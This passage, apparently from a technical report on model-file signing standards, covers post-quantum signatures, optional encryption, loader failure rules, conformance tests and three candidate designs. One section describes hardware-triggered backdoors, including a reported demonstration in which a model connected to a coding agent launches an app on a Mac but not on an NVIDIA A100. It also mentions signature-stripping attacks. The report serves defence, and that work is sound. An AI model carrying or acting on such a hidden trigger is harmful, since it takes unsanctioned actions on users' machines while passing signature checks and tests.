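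Replacing a signature method is much easier if the software was designed for it. According to Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026), Sigstore had one method written into most of its code. The company has since made the method configurable and written a version of ML-DSA to show that the new design can support it. Musings on Digital Identity's *Post-Quantum Signatures for JOSE and COSE* (2026) also reports the publication of RFC 9964, which defines how to use ML-DSA in two common signature formats. Hardware support is further behind, since the OMS tool accepts only elliptic-curve keys from hardware devices, according to securesign.

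During the move to quantum-resistant signatures, a developer might sign each model with both the old and new methods. If the user's software accepts either signature, an attacker with a quantum computer could delete the new one and forge the old one. Sigstore lists this "signature stripping" among its open questions. A model standard should let users set a date after which the new signature is required. The user's software, not the model file, should determine which methods are acceptable.

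### Encryption as an option

Encryption should be optional and separate from signing, so that anyone can check a signature without a secret key. Developers can do this by encrypting the weights before they sign the folder. They should normally leave the other files unencrypted so that people can inspect them.

The developer could also sign a hash of each decrypted tensor. Customers could then confirm that their copy has the same weights as the one an independent tester examined, even if each customer has a different key. But someone who guessed which public model the developer had started from could compare hashes to see which tensors were unchanged, so the standard should let developers omit or encrypt these hashes.

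### What the loader does when a check fails

A standard needs to define failure as carefully as success, because two loaders could otherwise treat the same altered model differently. These rules would cover the main cases:

| What happens | What the loader should do |
|---|---|
| The signature is valid but the signer is not the expected one | Stop |
| The user expects a signature and there is none | Stop |
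| The folder contains a file that is not in the manifest | Stop, or never open that file |
| The status record has expired | Stop, unless the user has set a rule for working offline |
| A tensor fails its check after others have loaded | Stop and discard the whole model |
| The verification program crashes | Stop |

The rule about missing signatures addresses a weakness in CryptoTensors, whose library opens an unencrypted replacement file without checking for a signature. The rule about late failures is necessary because a program that checks tensors one at a time may already have loaded part of the model into memory when it finds a bad one.

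If software refuses to load any model file that fails verification, a damaged file or a lost signature could take a hospital's model offline. An administrator may therefore need a way to override the rule. The override should apply only to one exact hash and leave a record, because a general "ignore errors" setting would probably stay on.

The checks also have to work wherever the model runs. Sigstore notes that the existing OMS command-line tools depend on Python and do not suit container-based systems. A written specification with test files would let developers implement the same checks in other languages and systems.

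### Tests for files and for outputs

The standard should require every loader to pass a shared set of tests with valid and invalid files. The invalid files should include leftover bytes, duplicate names, impossible sizes and altered signatures. The safetensors library still accepts a header that breaks the format's written rules, and a shared test would have exposed this.

Tests of outputs are just as important, because the same file can behave differently on different computers. In November 2026, the security company CertiK demonstrated this with a language model connected to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) reports that researchers typed the same greeting on two machines whose weight files had the same SHA-256 hash. The model opened the Calculator app when it ran on a Mac, but only replied politely when it ran on an NVIDIA A100 processor.

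The two systems handle some extremely small numbers differently, and the researchers had trained the model so that this difference determined whether it acted. The model did not check which machine it was on. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that an attacker can train a model to give different answers to the same input on different hardware.

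A signature could not reveal either attack, because the files are exactly what their maker signed. If a company tests a model on NVIDIA hardware and its staff run it on Macs, the test results may not apply. A signed test result should therefore list the hardware, software versions and number formats used, and the company should repeat important tests on the machines it will use. Even then, the tests would reveal the hidden behaviour only if they included an input that triggers it.

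The standard would also have to define when two outputs count as the same. Requiring identical numbers everywhere would reject many systems that nobody had tampered with, while a loose tolerance could hide an attack. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* shows that an auditor can often reproduce a language model's calculations exactly if the operator records enough about how the model ran. The auditor doesn't need the same hardware, because software can imitate the arithmetic of several NVIDIA processors. This could help an auditor check a particular run, but it would not make a Mac and an NVIDIA processor produce identical outputs.

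A practical standard could have two levels. The first would require recorded runs on supported hardware to match exactly. The second would apply to comparisons between different systems, and would set a tolerance for numerical differences and a separate limit on how many final answers may change.

### Three possible designs

Developers could meet these requirements with one universal format, with a signature field in each existing format, or with a common signed manifest that works with all of them:

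| Requirement | One universal format | A signature field in each format | A common signed manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict grammar | Yes | Only if each project tightens its rules | No, each format still needs its own rules |
| Templates, configuration and code | Yes, if the format holds them all | Only those inside the file | Yes |
| Checking one tensor | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the manifest lists tensor hashes |
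| Expected signers, withdrawals and versions | With outside records | With outside records | With outside records |
| Links to parent models | Yes | Yes, if all the formats use the same kind of link | Yes |
| Replaceable algorithms | One change | A change to every format | One change |
| Encryption | Built in | Separate for each format | Left to the format |
| Signature check before the loader reads the model | Difficult | Difficult | Yes |
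| Tests for reading files | One set | One set per format | One set, plus one per format |

All three designs would also need tests of outputs, which depend on the software and hardware as well as the file.

A universal format would have the most consistent rules but would take the most work to adopt. Every framework would need new software to save and load it, and developers would have to convert existing models. Conversion can fail or change a model's behaviour, and it breaks existing signatures. The format would also have to store everything from a scikit-learn object to a language model's chat template. It would probably not replace the old formats for a long time and could easily become one more format to support, since most repositories that added safetensors kept their pickle files.

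Signature fields would let people keep the formats they use now, and each signature would stay with its file. The effect on speed could be small. Zhu and colleagues found that the CryptoTensors library loaded ordinary, unencrypted files within about 5% of the usual time and read the header of a 3.72 GB model in 0.3 milliseconds. The larger drawback is that someone would have to design and maintain a separate scheme for each format, in every programming language that reads it. Pickle would be an especially poor fit, because the loader would have to find the signature without running the file's instructions. Developers would still need another signature for the files that accompany the weights.

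A common manifest would need the fewest changes to existing software, and OMS already provides much of it. The version that securesign documents can sign a model stored in a container registry, then check that the files on a user's disk match it. One signing system could therefore serve both model hubs and company registries. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) also describes an optional section for extra fields, with support planned for later. Developers could use these fields for version numbers and tensor hashes.

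A manifest creates work mainly for the people who use models. They have to hash the files, keep the signature with the model and maintain a list of expected signers. Publishers would have to run a service for status records. A manifest also does not make a dangerous format safe.

The common manifest is still the most practical of the three if it comes with a short set of rules for each format. The rules for GGUF could ban leftover bytes, those for ONNX could require loaders to check the hashes of external data, and those for pickle could require a restricted loader. Each project could adopt its rules at its own pace. Safetensors could later add signed tensor hashes to its header for programs that load one tensor at a time, without changing how the manifest works for other programs.
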